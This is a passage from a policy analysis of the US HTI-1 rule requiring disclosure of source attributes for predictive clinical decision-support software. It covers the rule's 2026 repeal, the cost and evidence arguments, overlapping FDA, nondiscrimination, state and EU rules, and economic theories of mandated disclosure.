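The restriction also fits poorly with the used-car argument. Disclosure can reward good developers only if hospitals see the attributes before they choose a product. The office had asked in 2023 whether to make them public, partly because buyers might otherwise struggle to compare tools. It gave up much of the competitive pressure it had hoped to create by leaving the attributes inside software that customers already used.

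Developers complained about staff time as much as money. In Electronic Health Reporter's *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 on Providers, HIT Developers*, the EHR Association listed decision support among four provisions with particular problems. It also objected that parts of the wider regulation depended on hospitals' cooperation, which Medicare's agency did nothing to encourage. Local test results for predictive tools are an example, since they come from hospitals. The office had dealt with this from the start by making those entries optional, and it recognised that small practices and rural hospitals might have too few staff or patients to produce them.

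The sharpest disagreement was over the deadline. HIMSS (2023), a health technology association whose members include 480 health care provider organisations, asked for a two-year delay for the decision-support requirements and a one-year delay for everything else. Other commenters suggested a separate criterion for predictive tools so that it could have a later date. ONC instead kept the original date for the decision-support requirements and postponed nearly every other new requirement in the regulation.

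It gave three reasons: much of the software already existed for the older decision-support criterion, the final duty covered fewer tools, and the technology was changing too quickly to wait. The regulation took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Notice*, which left less than ten months before the deadline. The EHR Association again listed the early date among its concerns in Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*.

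The office's reasons for the short deadline are more convincing for the software changes than for the information the software had to display. Developers could adapt existing screens and links fairly quickly. Testing a model for fairness, or finding out how someone had selected the training data years earlier, takes longer and has little to do with the older criterion. The office assumed that developers already had most of the compulsory information because they routinely produce it while building a model. A short deadline made vague entries more likely from developers that had not kept good records.

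### Commenters who wanted more than disclosure

Most commenters supported the proposal, and many hoped that disclosure would increase trust in predictive tools and help prevent bias. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, welcomed the proposal as filling a regulatory gap, but warned that the disclosed information was "just one part of quality determination". A minority considered any rule on AI premature. ONC answered that predictive tools were already spreading through hospitals.

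Several commenters said the proposal was too weak to hold developers accountable or ensure that a tool worked for all the patients hospitals used it on. One pointed out that it did not require equity testing across patient groups. ONC replied that the final rule included specific requirements on measures of validity and fairness, and that users would be able to see whether a developer had tested a model adequately. This answered only part of the criticism, because developers still chose which groups to compare and could sell a tool whatever the result.

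The office also gave up a way of learning from clinicians when it limited the electronic feedback function to rule-based prompts. It had proposed the function for all decision support. It had tried to introduce a similar function in 2015 but withdrew it after many commenters said their systems already had one. Later research found that the function was not widely available.

In 2023 developers objected again, and some warned that recording each user's action would reduce decision support to yes-or-no prompts. ONC rejected that argument and kept the requirement for rule-based prompts, noting that software could collect feedback without interrupting anyone. But it agreed with commenters who thought the recording was most appropriate for those prompts, and exempted predictive tools. The exemption is hard to justify, because a hospital needs such a record more when nobody can read the reasoning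 behind an alert.

The final rule strengthened the disclosures by adding a continuing duty to keep the attributes up to date. The proposal would have required a yearly review of the risk documents only.

The final rule was weaker on verification than the proposal. ASTP/ONC had proposed that developers compile detailed records of their risk work and hand them over on request. An official who doubted a claim about fairness or safety could then have compared it with the developer's own analysis. ONC dropped this requirement along with the attestation, saying that its changes responded to both supporters and opponents and would simplify the programme. Keeping such records would have taken developers some effort, but they had to do the underlying analysis anyway, and the government would have needed to read the records only when it had a reason to.

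## Why the requirement was repealed, and which duties remain

Developers had been displaying the attributes for less than a year when ASTP/ONC proposed, on 29 December 2025, to abolish the requirement. This was a small part of a larger proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, which was open for comment until 27 February 2026. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the office had also planned to abolish the 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the disclosure duty also wanted to keep it, but the office removed it anyway.

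### What the final rule removes

The decision-support criterion remains, but without its disclosure and risk-management parts. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deletions. Developers no longer have to provide the source attributes or the screens for reading and editing them. They no longer have to analyse, reduce and govern the risks of the predictive tools they supply, or continue to review and update all this material. Because the risk practices are no longer required, developers don't have to publish a summary of them either.

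The repeal also affects software that doesn't use AI. ASTP/ONC proposed removing the whole paragraph on source attributes, including the shorter list for prompts that follow fixed rules, and Pennic reports that the final rule does so. Certified software therefore no longer has to show the research or guideline behind a prompt, which ONC had required since 2012. The office justified the repeal mostly with reasons about AI and said little about why software should no longer have to give doctors these citations.

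Certified software also no longer has to give hospitals fields for describing models they built themselves or bought from another developer, or let them add their own test results to a developer's entries. Some hospitals will keep these records separately, in a spreadsheet or a governance system.

The remaining duties mostly require that the software can run decision support. Users chosen by the hospital must still be able to switch on both rule-based and predictive tools. The proposal shortened the list of data that predictive tools must be able to use, leaving items such as diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes. It kept the function that lets clinicians comment on rule-based prompts and lets the hospital export what they did in response. A certified product must therefore support predictive tools, but its developer does not have to describe any that it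 supplies.

The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so in early December the disclosure duty still applies. Developers may keep their screens after that date, and some probably will. ASTP/ONC predicted that some developers would keep another function it proposed to drop, a list of patients' implanted devices, because removing it from existing products would cost money and annoy customers. This argument is weaker for disclosures, since a description of a model becomes outdated unless somebody keeps testing the model and correcting the text, while a list of implants stays useful as long as the software works.

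### Whether anyone opened the disclosures

In the proposal, ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute. It also reported no public evidence that disclosure had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals and clinicians to value the information when deciding whether to use a tool.

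The only positive evidence it cited was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, the developers' trade group, in which developers reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while caring for patients. This is plausible, because a nurse responding to an alert is unlikely to stop and read about training data. But the letter came from companies that wanted the duty removed, and they sent it less than four months after the disclosures first reached hospitals. The letter was also about clinicians during care, so it could not support a conclusion about administrators.

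The rest of the argument relies on a lack of public evidence, but the 2024 rule did not require anyone to produce that evidence. The attributes were inside customers' software, where outsiders could not see them. Developers did not have to count how often users opened them, and hospitals did not have to report whether an entry changed a decision. If a committee had rejected a sepsis model after reading its test results, the office would probably never have heard about it.

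ASTP/ONC used better evidence elsewhere in the same proposal. It cited developers' real-world test results for 2024 to show that hospitals routinely used a function for reconciling records from different providers. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medicines. The office also counted certified products to show weak interest in other functions, and found that only 54 of 707 active certifications covered care plans. It gave no comparable figure for the disclosures. Before deciding that nobody had opened the disclosure screens, it could have asked the largest developers how many times users had opened them in 2025 and how many of those users sat on committees.

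Such figures will now be harder to get. According to Gayed, developers will no longer prepare annual real-world testing plans and will report results only for certain data-exchange functions. He also says they will attest to the usability of their software instead of testing it in a laboratory, as they did before.

By October the office was making a more cautious claim. According to Nonalgorithmic and Pennic's fellow trade writers, it said that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care. This is more plausible than the suggestion that nobody opened them, but it also leaves out the administrators.

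### Benefits that never appeared

The office argued more convincingly that the benefits it had forecast were not appearing. In 2024 it had predicted that disclosure would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and it had estimated the value of this for two examples, sepsis detection and hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented. For sepsis alone, it expected savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals switching to more sensitive models. In the 2025 proposal, it said it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and that it understood the benefits "are not being realized".

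The office was right to doubt its $3 billion forecast, which depended on several steps. Developers had to report useful figures, somebody at the hospital had to read and understand them, the hospital had to have a better model available, and staff had to act on its alerts. The first step could easily fail because the rule let developers choose their own measures and leave external results blank.

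The office had adopted the duty without evidence that it would work, but it was much too early to conclude that the duty had no benefit. Hospitals take months to choose and install a predictive tool, and researchers need even longer to compare patients before and after. The duty began in January 2025, so a study of its effects could hardly have appeared by December, when the office proposed to repeal it.

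### What the duty cost

HHS puts the savings from the 2026 rule at $1.55 billion, and many accounts of the repeal repeat the figure. Pennic gives its basis as $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing for ever, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. The present value of a permanent yearly sum is the sum divided by the discount rate:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion.

The headline figure is therefore a modest annual saving added up over an unlimited future. It covers all 21 changed criteria and the lighter testing requirements, not just the disclosure duty. On this figure, repealing the disclosure duty saves the whole industry at most $108.1 million a year, and less if the other 20 changes save anything.

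Even that ceiling is low compared with the savings the office once expected from sepsis tools alone, which were up to $3 billion over ten years, or an average of up to $300 million a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates treat time differently, but it shows that the case for repeal depends on the benefits not having materialized. If even half of the forecast sepsis savings had materialized, the duty would have been worth keeping at any cost consistent with the office's own total.

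ASTP/ONC also argued that the duty held back innovation and investment. Its evidence was again developers' statements that the requirements were burdensome and harmed growth. It named no product that a company had delayed or abandoned and gave no investment figures. Its one concrete example of waste was that certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard federal data set, including telephone numbers, which hardly any model would need. This burden was real, but it came from a different part of the criterion, and the office proposed to fix it separately by shortening the list of data.

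In the final rule, ASTP/ONC predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. This is hard to reconcile with its used-car argument from 2023. More sellers do not help buyers who cannot tell good tools from bad ones, and may make matters worse if new sellers are free to test less.

### The presidential orders and the complaint about unequal treatment

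The repeal also had a political reason. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI development and ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the disclosures more than six months before Biden's order, but said that they shared that order's aims and that removing them would comply with Trump's order. A separate Trump order directed agencies to cut the private cost of regulation generally.

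The developers' complaint about unequal treatment deserved more attention. In their 2025 letter, they called it "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on developers of certified software but not on the many other technology companies selling health AI. They were right about the gap, because companies that sold models directly to hospitals had no duty to describe those models.

But the gap existed partly because the same developers had objected in 2023 to being held responsible for other companies' products, and the office had narrowed its plans in response. In the 2025 proposal, the office conceded that it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike. Since it could not extend the duty to everyone, it chose to drop the duty entirely.

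### What supporters and opponents said

The developers welcomed the final rule. On the day of its release, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the office had adopted several of its recommendations, and thanked the office for postponing changes to the separate rules on information blocking. Its statement does not mention the attributes. Nonalgorithmic reports that Tom Keane, who heads the office, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". Gayed made the supporters' argument more bluntly, writing that hospitals were paying engineers to build a screen nobody read.

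The fullest published objection came from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a February 2026 comment that responded to each of the office's reasons (California Department of Justice, 2026). The department cited court decisions holding that an agency cannot justify a regulation merely by pointing to a presidential order. It rejected the complaint about unequal treatment as a "lowest common denominator" theory, because certified products are so widespread that their standards influence the whole industry. It also argued that the office had considered the burden on developers but not the burden the repeal would place on hospitals.

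In August 2022 the department began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the seller had built its models, and important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

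These answers show that hospitals needed information, and they are hard to reconcile with the office's view that it had no value to them. But the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the attributes, so most of it describes the problem the 2024 rule was meant to solve, not whether the rule solved it. The department also cites the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. The coalition found that about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, and it introduced its own model card in 36 health systems. The ratings are weaker evidence than a record of use would be. A successful voluntary card could support either side, because it suggests both that hospitals want the information and that some can get it without a federal rule.

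The department's most useful proposal was that if staff found the disclosures hard to use, the office should revisit their content before abandoning them. The office could, for instance, have required every developer to report the same few accuracy measures and define the predicted outcome exactly, and dropped entries that nobody needed. In its four reasons for the repeal, the office did not explain why a shorter and better list would have failed.

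The department also cited Texas's 2024 settlement with a health AI company over allegedly false claims about its products to argue that hospitals cannot simply trust sellers. The case is at least as good an argument for checking what developers write, which the 2024 rule also did not provide for.

### Procurement and governance teams as readers

According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters argued that the disclosures were for the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor tools, and that the office had considered the wrong readers. A committee could ask for the attributes before switching on a model, and later compare what the developer had promised with what the model did.

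The design of the 2024 rule partly supports them. A hospital could let only its purchasing staff see the attributes, so bedside nurses' lack of interest does not by itself show that the rule failed. The argument is stronger for approving tools than for buying them, though, because only existing customers had a right to see the attributes. A hospital could use the attributes to decide which tools in its existing system to switch on, which hospitals do far more often than they replace the system.

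Governance teams also appear to have found a use for the list. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, makes the attributes a required item when a hospital vets a clinical AI tool, although a checklist cannot show whether anyone rejected a tool after reading the entries. It also says that several large centres adopted the model card format for tools they had built themselves. The guide is wrong that the rule required this. Still, the misreading may have done more good than a correct reading, because it led hospitals to document their own models, which would otherwise have had no description.

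In its short answer, the office acknowledged the value of transparency but still removed the requirement, Nonalgorithmic reports. Gayed adds that the office had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and that the duty applied to a relatively limited group of developers. Neither point addresses the objection, because the cost estimate does not depend on who reads the entries, and the group includes the developers whose record systems most US hospitals use.

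The office's decision on privacy and security makes the answer look even weaker. It accepted that removing the criteria would shift work to hospitals, which would have to check that the software protected patients' data. Small and rural hospitals were the most worried because they have the least power to demand this protection in a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security, while the market can settle how a company explains its AI. But a predictive model's accuracy is also hard for buyers to verify. A hospital needs its own data, a statistician and usually several months of results, and a rural hospital may have none of these.

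Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. A large university system could probably insist on this, but a 25-bed hospital that gets its record system through a bigger neighbour probably could not. The small hospital would also lose the entries that the developer had once written for everybody.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override each tool, based on a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. No source attribute would have revealed this, because the rule did not require a record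 of overrides for predictive tools, and the entry on funding covered who had paid for a tool's technical implementation, not whether its maker earned more from denials.

### What the Food and Drug Administration covers

Finally, the office argued that other rules already deal with safety, citing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

Software that counts as a device faces much stricter requirements than ONC imposed. Its maker usually needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it, and must support its claims with evidence. Most makers of AI devices obtain authorisation by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The label must state the intended use and give directions and warnings. After the sale, the maker must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.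 Significant changes to the model need a new review, unless the FDA has approved a plan for them in advance. The agency also publishes summaries of its decisions, though they vary widely in detail. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that labels describe the training data and the model's results for different groups of patients, and suggested a model card as a format.

However, much hospital software is exempt. Under the 2016 law, decision-support software for professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must be meant to support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

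The FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, while ONC was taking comments on its own proposed repeal. The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave only one recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

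Software for urgent decisions is less likely to be exempt, because someone with only minutes to act cannot review the basis for an alarm. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. By then, however, hospitals had used sepsis alerts, including Epic's first model, for years without FDA authorisation. Guidance does not bind companies, and a developer generally decides for itself whether its software is exempt. A readmission score that helps a case manager choose whom to telephone is harder to classify than a sepsis alarm. A model that predicts missed appointments is easier to classify, because Congress also exempted hospital administration software.

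The fourth condition preserves a little disclosure. The FDA advises developers of exempt software to describe in plain language its purpose, its intended users and patients, the data behind it and the results of its validation, so that a professional can review its recommendations. This gives developers that want to avoid device regulation a reason to keep explaining their models. It is the nearest federal replacement for the attributes, but it is advice, and the companies it addresses may never contact the FDA. Complex models have a weaker claim to the exemption because their predictions are harder to explain, though nobody may test that claim until something goes wrong.

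### The rule against discrimination

The nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not the tools use AI. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

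Its duties fall on the hospital, which often does not know what a purchased model contains. HHS said in 2024 that it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told it about possible discrimination. The source attributes were an obvious place to look, since developers had to state there whether a tool used race, sex, date of birth or disability status. ONC cited this rule to justify removing the disclosure, but hospitals were using the disclosure to comply with the rule, or at least could have used it that way. The California Department of Justice is therefore right that the repeal makes compliance harder.

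Checking for protected inputs would also miss some of the worst cases. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting their costs did not use race as an input, so a hospital checking its list of variables would have found nothing. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital could not discover the problem without knowing what the model predicted. And the rule does not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

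The rule's specific duties don't cover scheduling either, because HHS limited them to tools that support clinical decisions. At the University of California, San Francisco, staff used a model's predictions of missed appointments to decide which slots to double-book, and poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. The 2024 rule covered such models if a health-record company supplied them. With the repeal, neither the FDA nor section 92.210 requires anyone to describe them, although broader civil rights law still prohibits the discrimination.

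### State laws

California's attorney general has warned that double-booking patients because software classifies them as the type of person who misses appointments could break state law. Using past insurance claims to decide who gets extra care could also break the law if it disadvantages people who previously had little access to care. These warnings rest on existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Those laws give patients and prosecutors grounds to act after harm has occurred, but they do not provide hospitals with advance information about how well a model works.

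The newer state laws on clinical AI mostly govern what patients are told. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities and doctors' offices to add a notice when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Neither law covers any of the nine categories of source attributes, and the notices contain nothing about training data or accuracy.

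Colorado came closer with its AI law, which, as first passed in 2024, would have required developers of high-risk systems to give their customers documents on intended uses, training data, known limitations and testing. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before any of these duties applied.

### Europe's slower but broader duties

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The maker must tell users the software's intended purpose, the patients it is meant for, its limitations and any warnings, and must monitor the product once hospitals use it. The regulation has no broad exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

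The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. Makers will have to manage risks, check their data for possible bias and provide instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and facts about its training data. These duties were due to begin in August 2027, but in 2026 European legislators agreed to delay them until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed to take medical devices out of the Act's directly applicable requirements, so the final duties may be lighter.

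The table compares what these rules require with the nine categories of the 2024 rule. FDA entries apply only to software the agency regulates as a device, and the EU dates are correct only if the current timetable holds.

| Category in the 2024 rule | FDA device rules | 45 CFR 92.210 | EU device rules and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Details and output | Maker and output on the label, but not the funder | Not covered | Maker and output, but not the funder |
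| 2. Purpose | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 3. Cautioned out-of-scope use | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 4. Development and inputs | FDA may examine them; draft guidance recommends telling users | Hospital must look for inputs measuring six protected characteristics | Facts about training data where appropriate, from August 2028 |
| 5. Fairness in development | FDA may examine it | Hospital must try to reduce discrimination from the tools it identifies | Maker must check data for bias, from August 2028 |
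| 6. External validation process | Depends on the evidence the FDA asks for | Not covered | Clinical evaluation, not necessarily at outside hospitals |
| 7. Quantitative measures | Results go to the FDA, which publishes some | Not covered | Accuracy in the instructions, from August 2028 |
| 8. Ongoing maintenance | Complaints and incident reports, but no routine accuracy figures | Continuing search for discrimination only | Maker must monitor the product after sale |
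| 9. Updates | New review of significant changes, or a plan approved in advance | Not covered | New assessment of significant changes |

For an authorised device, the FDA's requirements largely replace the lost disclosures and add an official check that ONC's programme lacked. Hospitals lose the most information when a tool is exempt from those requirements or its maker believes it is. For example, a hospital that starts using a readmission score in January 2027 must find out whether the score uses age or sex and, if it does, make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination. But if the score is not a device, no federal rule entitles the hospital to know which patients' data the developer trained it on, how accurate it was in testing, or whether anyone has tested it since.

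## Theory: how disclosure could expose a faulty model

How much a hospital loses without a right to these facts depends on how it could have used them. Disclosing the 31 attributes could improve a model only if somebody acted on what the developer wrote, or if the developer changed its behavior because it knew others might read it.

### Four routes from a description to a better decision

A clinician might adjust how much to trust a score. Suppose a doctor sees a readmission risk of 40% and knows from one of the model's entries that its predictions run about a third too high at hospitals like hers. She can treat the risk as about 30% and offer the last follow-up slot to someone else. To do this, she must have access to the entry, find or remember it in time, understand it, and be free to depart from the score. The entry must also help her tell good predictions from bad ones. If a poor AUC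 only makes her distrust every alert, she will ignore the correct ones too.

A hospital might reject a tool or choose a different one. Its committee has more time than the doctor, but to compare figures it needs the same measure, calculated the same way, on similar patients. It also needs an alternative, which could be a rival product but realistically is often leaving the tool switched off. The committee must also see the entries before it decides.

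A developer might test more because customers will see the results. This doesn't require many readers, since a company that expects one important customer to ask about a missing external result already has a reason to run the test. Companies in other industries have reacted to disclosure in advance. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. But a bad or missing result must be able to hurt the developer, for example through a lost sale or public embarrassment, and there is little risk of either when only existing customers can see the entries.

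An entry that nobody reads at first may still matter later as a record. If a developer writes that its model had an AUC of 0.74 on patients discharged between 2017 and 2019, a hospital that measures 0.60 can dispute that claim, which it couldn't do if the entry said only "supports care teams in discharge planning." A useful record needs specific wording, a dated copy that nobody has overwritten, and someone with a legal or contractual reason to rely on it. The 2024 rule didn't guarantee either of the first two.

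Hospitals had the clearest reason to want such a record. Before HHS finished its nondiscrimination rule, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* warned that health care providers, rather than AI developers, would probably be liable for what the tools did, and so needed information about them. The record could also count against a hospital, because managers who ignored a warning in their own software could hardly claim ignorance.

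ASTP/ONC's complaint that nobody opened the attributes is therefore only partly relevant. Even if no nurse ever opens the screen, a company may run an extra test in case a customer looks, and a court may read an entry years later. Extra testing would show up as more entries with external results, and the office could have asked developers for the number of those entries as well.

### When silence is bad news

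ASTP/ONC based its case for the mandate on Akerlof's used-car market, in which the owner of a good car cannot prove that it is good. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, a well-known economic argument suggests that no mandate is necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The buyer should also conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best by giving the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whom the buyer will never deal with again.

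The same reasoning can apply to models. Suppose five developers sell sepsis models, and each knows its model's AUC at outside hospitals. Hospitals know the five values are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, but not which developer has which. They pay more for a model they expect to be more accurate.

| AUCs of developers still silent | Average, and so the hospitals' best guess | Who gains by publishing |
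|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70 | Developers at 0.75 and 0.80 |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.65 | Developer at 0.70 |
| 0.60, 0.65 | 0.625 | Developer at 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, and hospitals can work out its AUC anyway.

Several of the assumptions behind this result do not hold for hospital software. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, and buyers know that he knows. But a developer may never have tested its model at another hospital. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each AUC, and only one of each pair has run an external test. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average AUC is 0.70. The tested companies at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 still publish. But the tested companies at 0.60 and 0.65 can now stay silent and pass for untested ones. Hospitals will overrate both of their models,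 because the average AUC among the silent companies is about 0.68.

A mandate can prevent this concealment. Under the 2024 rule, a developer that had an external result had to report it, so an honest "not available" meant that the developer had no result. But this duty can also discourage testing. If hospitals treat an untested model as average, a company that does not know its model's quality gains nothing on average from testing it, and must pay for the test and publish any bad result. A company that suspects its model is poor has even less reason to test it. The duty to disclose encourages testing only if hospitals treat a missing result as a bad sign, or if the rule in effect requires the test, which the 2024 rule did not do for external data.

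The argument also requires that anyone can easily check a claim after the sale, as with the weight of a diamond. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers a patient could understand only after years of medical training. The doctor could instead call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to understand but hard to check. A developer's claim that a model is "clinically validated" has the same defect. An AUC is more precise but still hard for a hospital to verify.

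Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result as Grossman for a salesman with many facts about a product, provided that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding some. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has tested its model at six hospitals and found AUCs of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61, and the buyer will read only two. The developer reports 0.81 and 0.78. A buyer who knows that the developer reports its best results concludes that the other four are no better than 0.78. A buyer who assumes the two results are typical expects an average of about 0.80, but the average across all six hospitals is 0.72.

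The best economic argument for a fixed list of attributes is that a developer that must answer set questions cannot disclose only flattering information. The 2024 rule lost part of this advantage by letting developers choose their own accuracy measures.

The theory also depends on buyers questioning sellers' claims, but many of the hospitals in California's inquiry accepted a seller's assurance that its tool was unbiased.

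Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is hard to describe. A carmaker doesn't have to explain how well it builds its cars if it pays for breakdowns. Similarly, a developer could promise a refund if its sepsis model caught fewer than 70% of cases in a hospital's first year, and hospitals would have reason to doubt a company that refused. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. A model's accuracy also depends on the hospital's patients and on how staff record data, so a developer with a good model might have sound reasons to refuse.

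### The case against mandated disclosure

Readers may not use a disclosure even if it is complete and honest. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that compulsory disclosure regularly fails. They argue that it fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it well, and readers must notice, understand and apply it. As a hypothetical example, if disclosure took six independent steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time.

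More information can easily make matters worse. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and it competes for attention with every other disclosure a person receives. Lawmakers tend to overlook this competition because they consider each mandate separately. A nurse might manage 31 entries for one predictive tool but would face 372 if she worked with twelve such tools.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that mandates grow and rarely shrink, because each new scandal suggests another item to disclose and nobody campaigns to remove one. The 2026 repeal is an exception, and the companies required to disclose campaigned for it.

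Some of the harms they describe could arise even if nobody reads a disclosure. The cost of preparing one is largely fixed, so it burdens a small company more than a large one. Formal disclosure can also weaken other protections. American courts are more willing to strike out an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, so disclosing a bad term properly may keep it enforceable. Similarly, a developer that had listed a limitation of its model might argue that the hospital had accepted the risk. Officials who have required disclosure may also think they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in stronger rules.

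Their criticism applies better to clinicians than to hospital committees. It is aimed mainly at the standard notice given to an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar and complex choice, such as a mortgage. The critics accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that very simple information can help. A nurse sees alerts every day, but she has little time and rarely has to judge a model's validation. A committee that reviews several tools a year can learn what to look for.

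Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that such expert readers justify a mandate, because they can demand information without one and may negotiate benefits that nobody else shares. The first objection is weak here, because many hospitals in California's inquiry were professional buyers and still lacked basic facts about their tools. The second is more serious. If a large hospital's questions lead a developer to correct a model, every customer may benefit, but if the hospital switches the tool off instead, a small hospital elsewhere won't learn about the fault.

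### When readers use what companies disclose

In The Regulatory Review, a reviewer of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book on the subject complained that they had overreached and ignored many cases where disclosure seems to work. Fung and colleagues had already proposed why some mandates work and others do not. They argue that information changes behaviour when it becomes "embedded" in decisions people already make. People must receive the information at the right time and place in a convenient form, understand it, and think it helps them get something they want. The companies must then notice how people respond and have a reason to change.

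Fung and colleagues applied this test to eight American policies. They rated corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage lending data highly effective. They rated nutrition labels, reports of toxic pollution and warnings about workplace chemicals moderately effective, and reports of medical errors and advance notice of factory closures ineffective.

The rules on workplace chemicals are the closest parallel to the source attributes. Manufacturers had to give employers a data sheet on each hazardous substance, and employers had to make the sheets available to workers. Workers understood only about 60% of the information, and few could easily change jobs or working conditions. But 30% of the employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals in response. The sheets helped the companies that bought chemicals more than the people who handled them. Source attributes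 might similarly help the people who approve a tool, even if they don't help the nurse who receives its alerts. Their quality may also be a concern, since employers had wide discretion over the data sheets and many were inaccurate.

Disclosing mortgage data worked largely because powerful organisations used the data. Community groups used them to build cases against particular banks, and regulators considered them when banks asked permission to merge. The 2024 rule gave officials no similar reason to read a developer's entries.

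Medical error reports failed partly because patients had few real choices and kept relying on doctors, friends and family. Some report cards on surgery may have discouraged surgeons from operating on very ill patients. Developers could similarly respond to accuracy figures by choosing patients or outcomes that are easy to predict.

Restaurant hygiene grades look like the clearest success of disclosure, but the fall in illness linked to them did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed it with more data and better methods in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to show an A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they decide where to eat. Jin and Leslie credited the grades with better hygiene and found a 20% fall in hospital stays for food-borne illness. Ben-Shahar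 and Schneider cited this research, as did Fung, Graham and Weil (2009) in *What Makes Transparency Work?*. Ho and colleagues point to a record salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which complicates comparisons between Los Angeles and the rest of the state.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. That comparison matters most if the outbreak was regional, so the health benefit is doubtful. A simple grade in the right place may still influence where people eat, but researchers have not clearly shown that it reduces illness.

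### Which faults a truthful card would show

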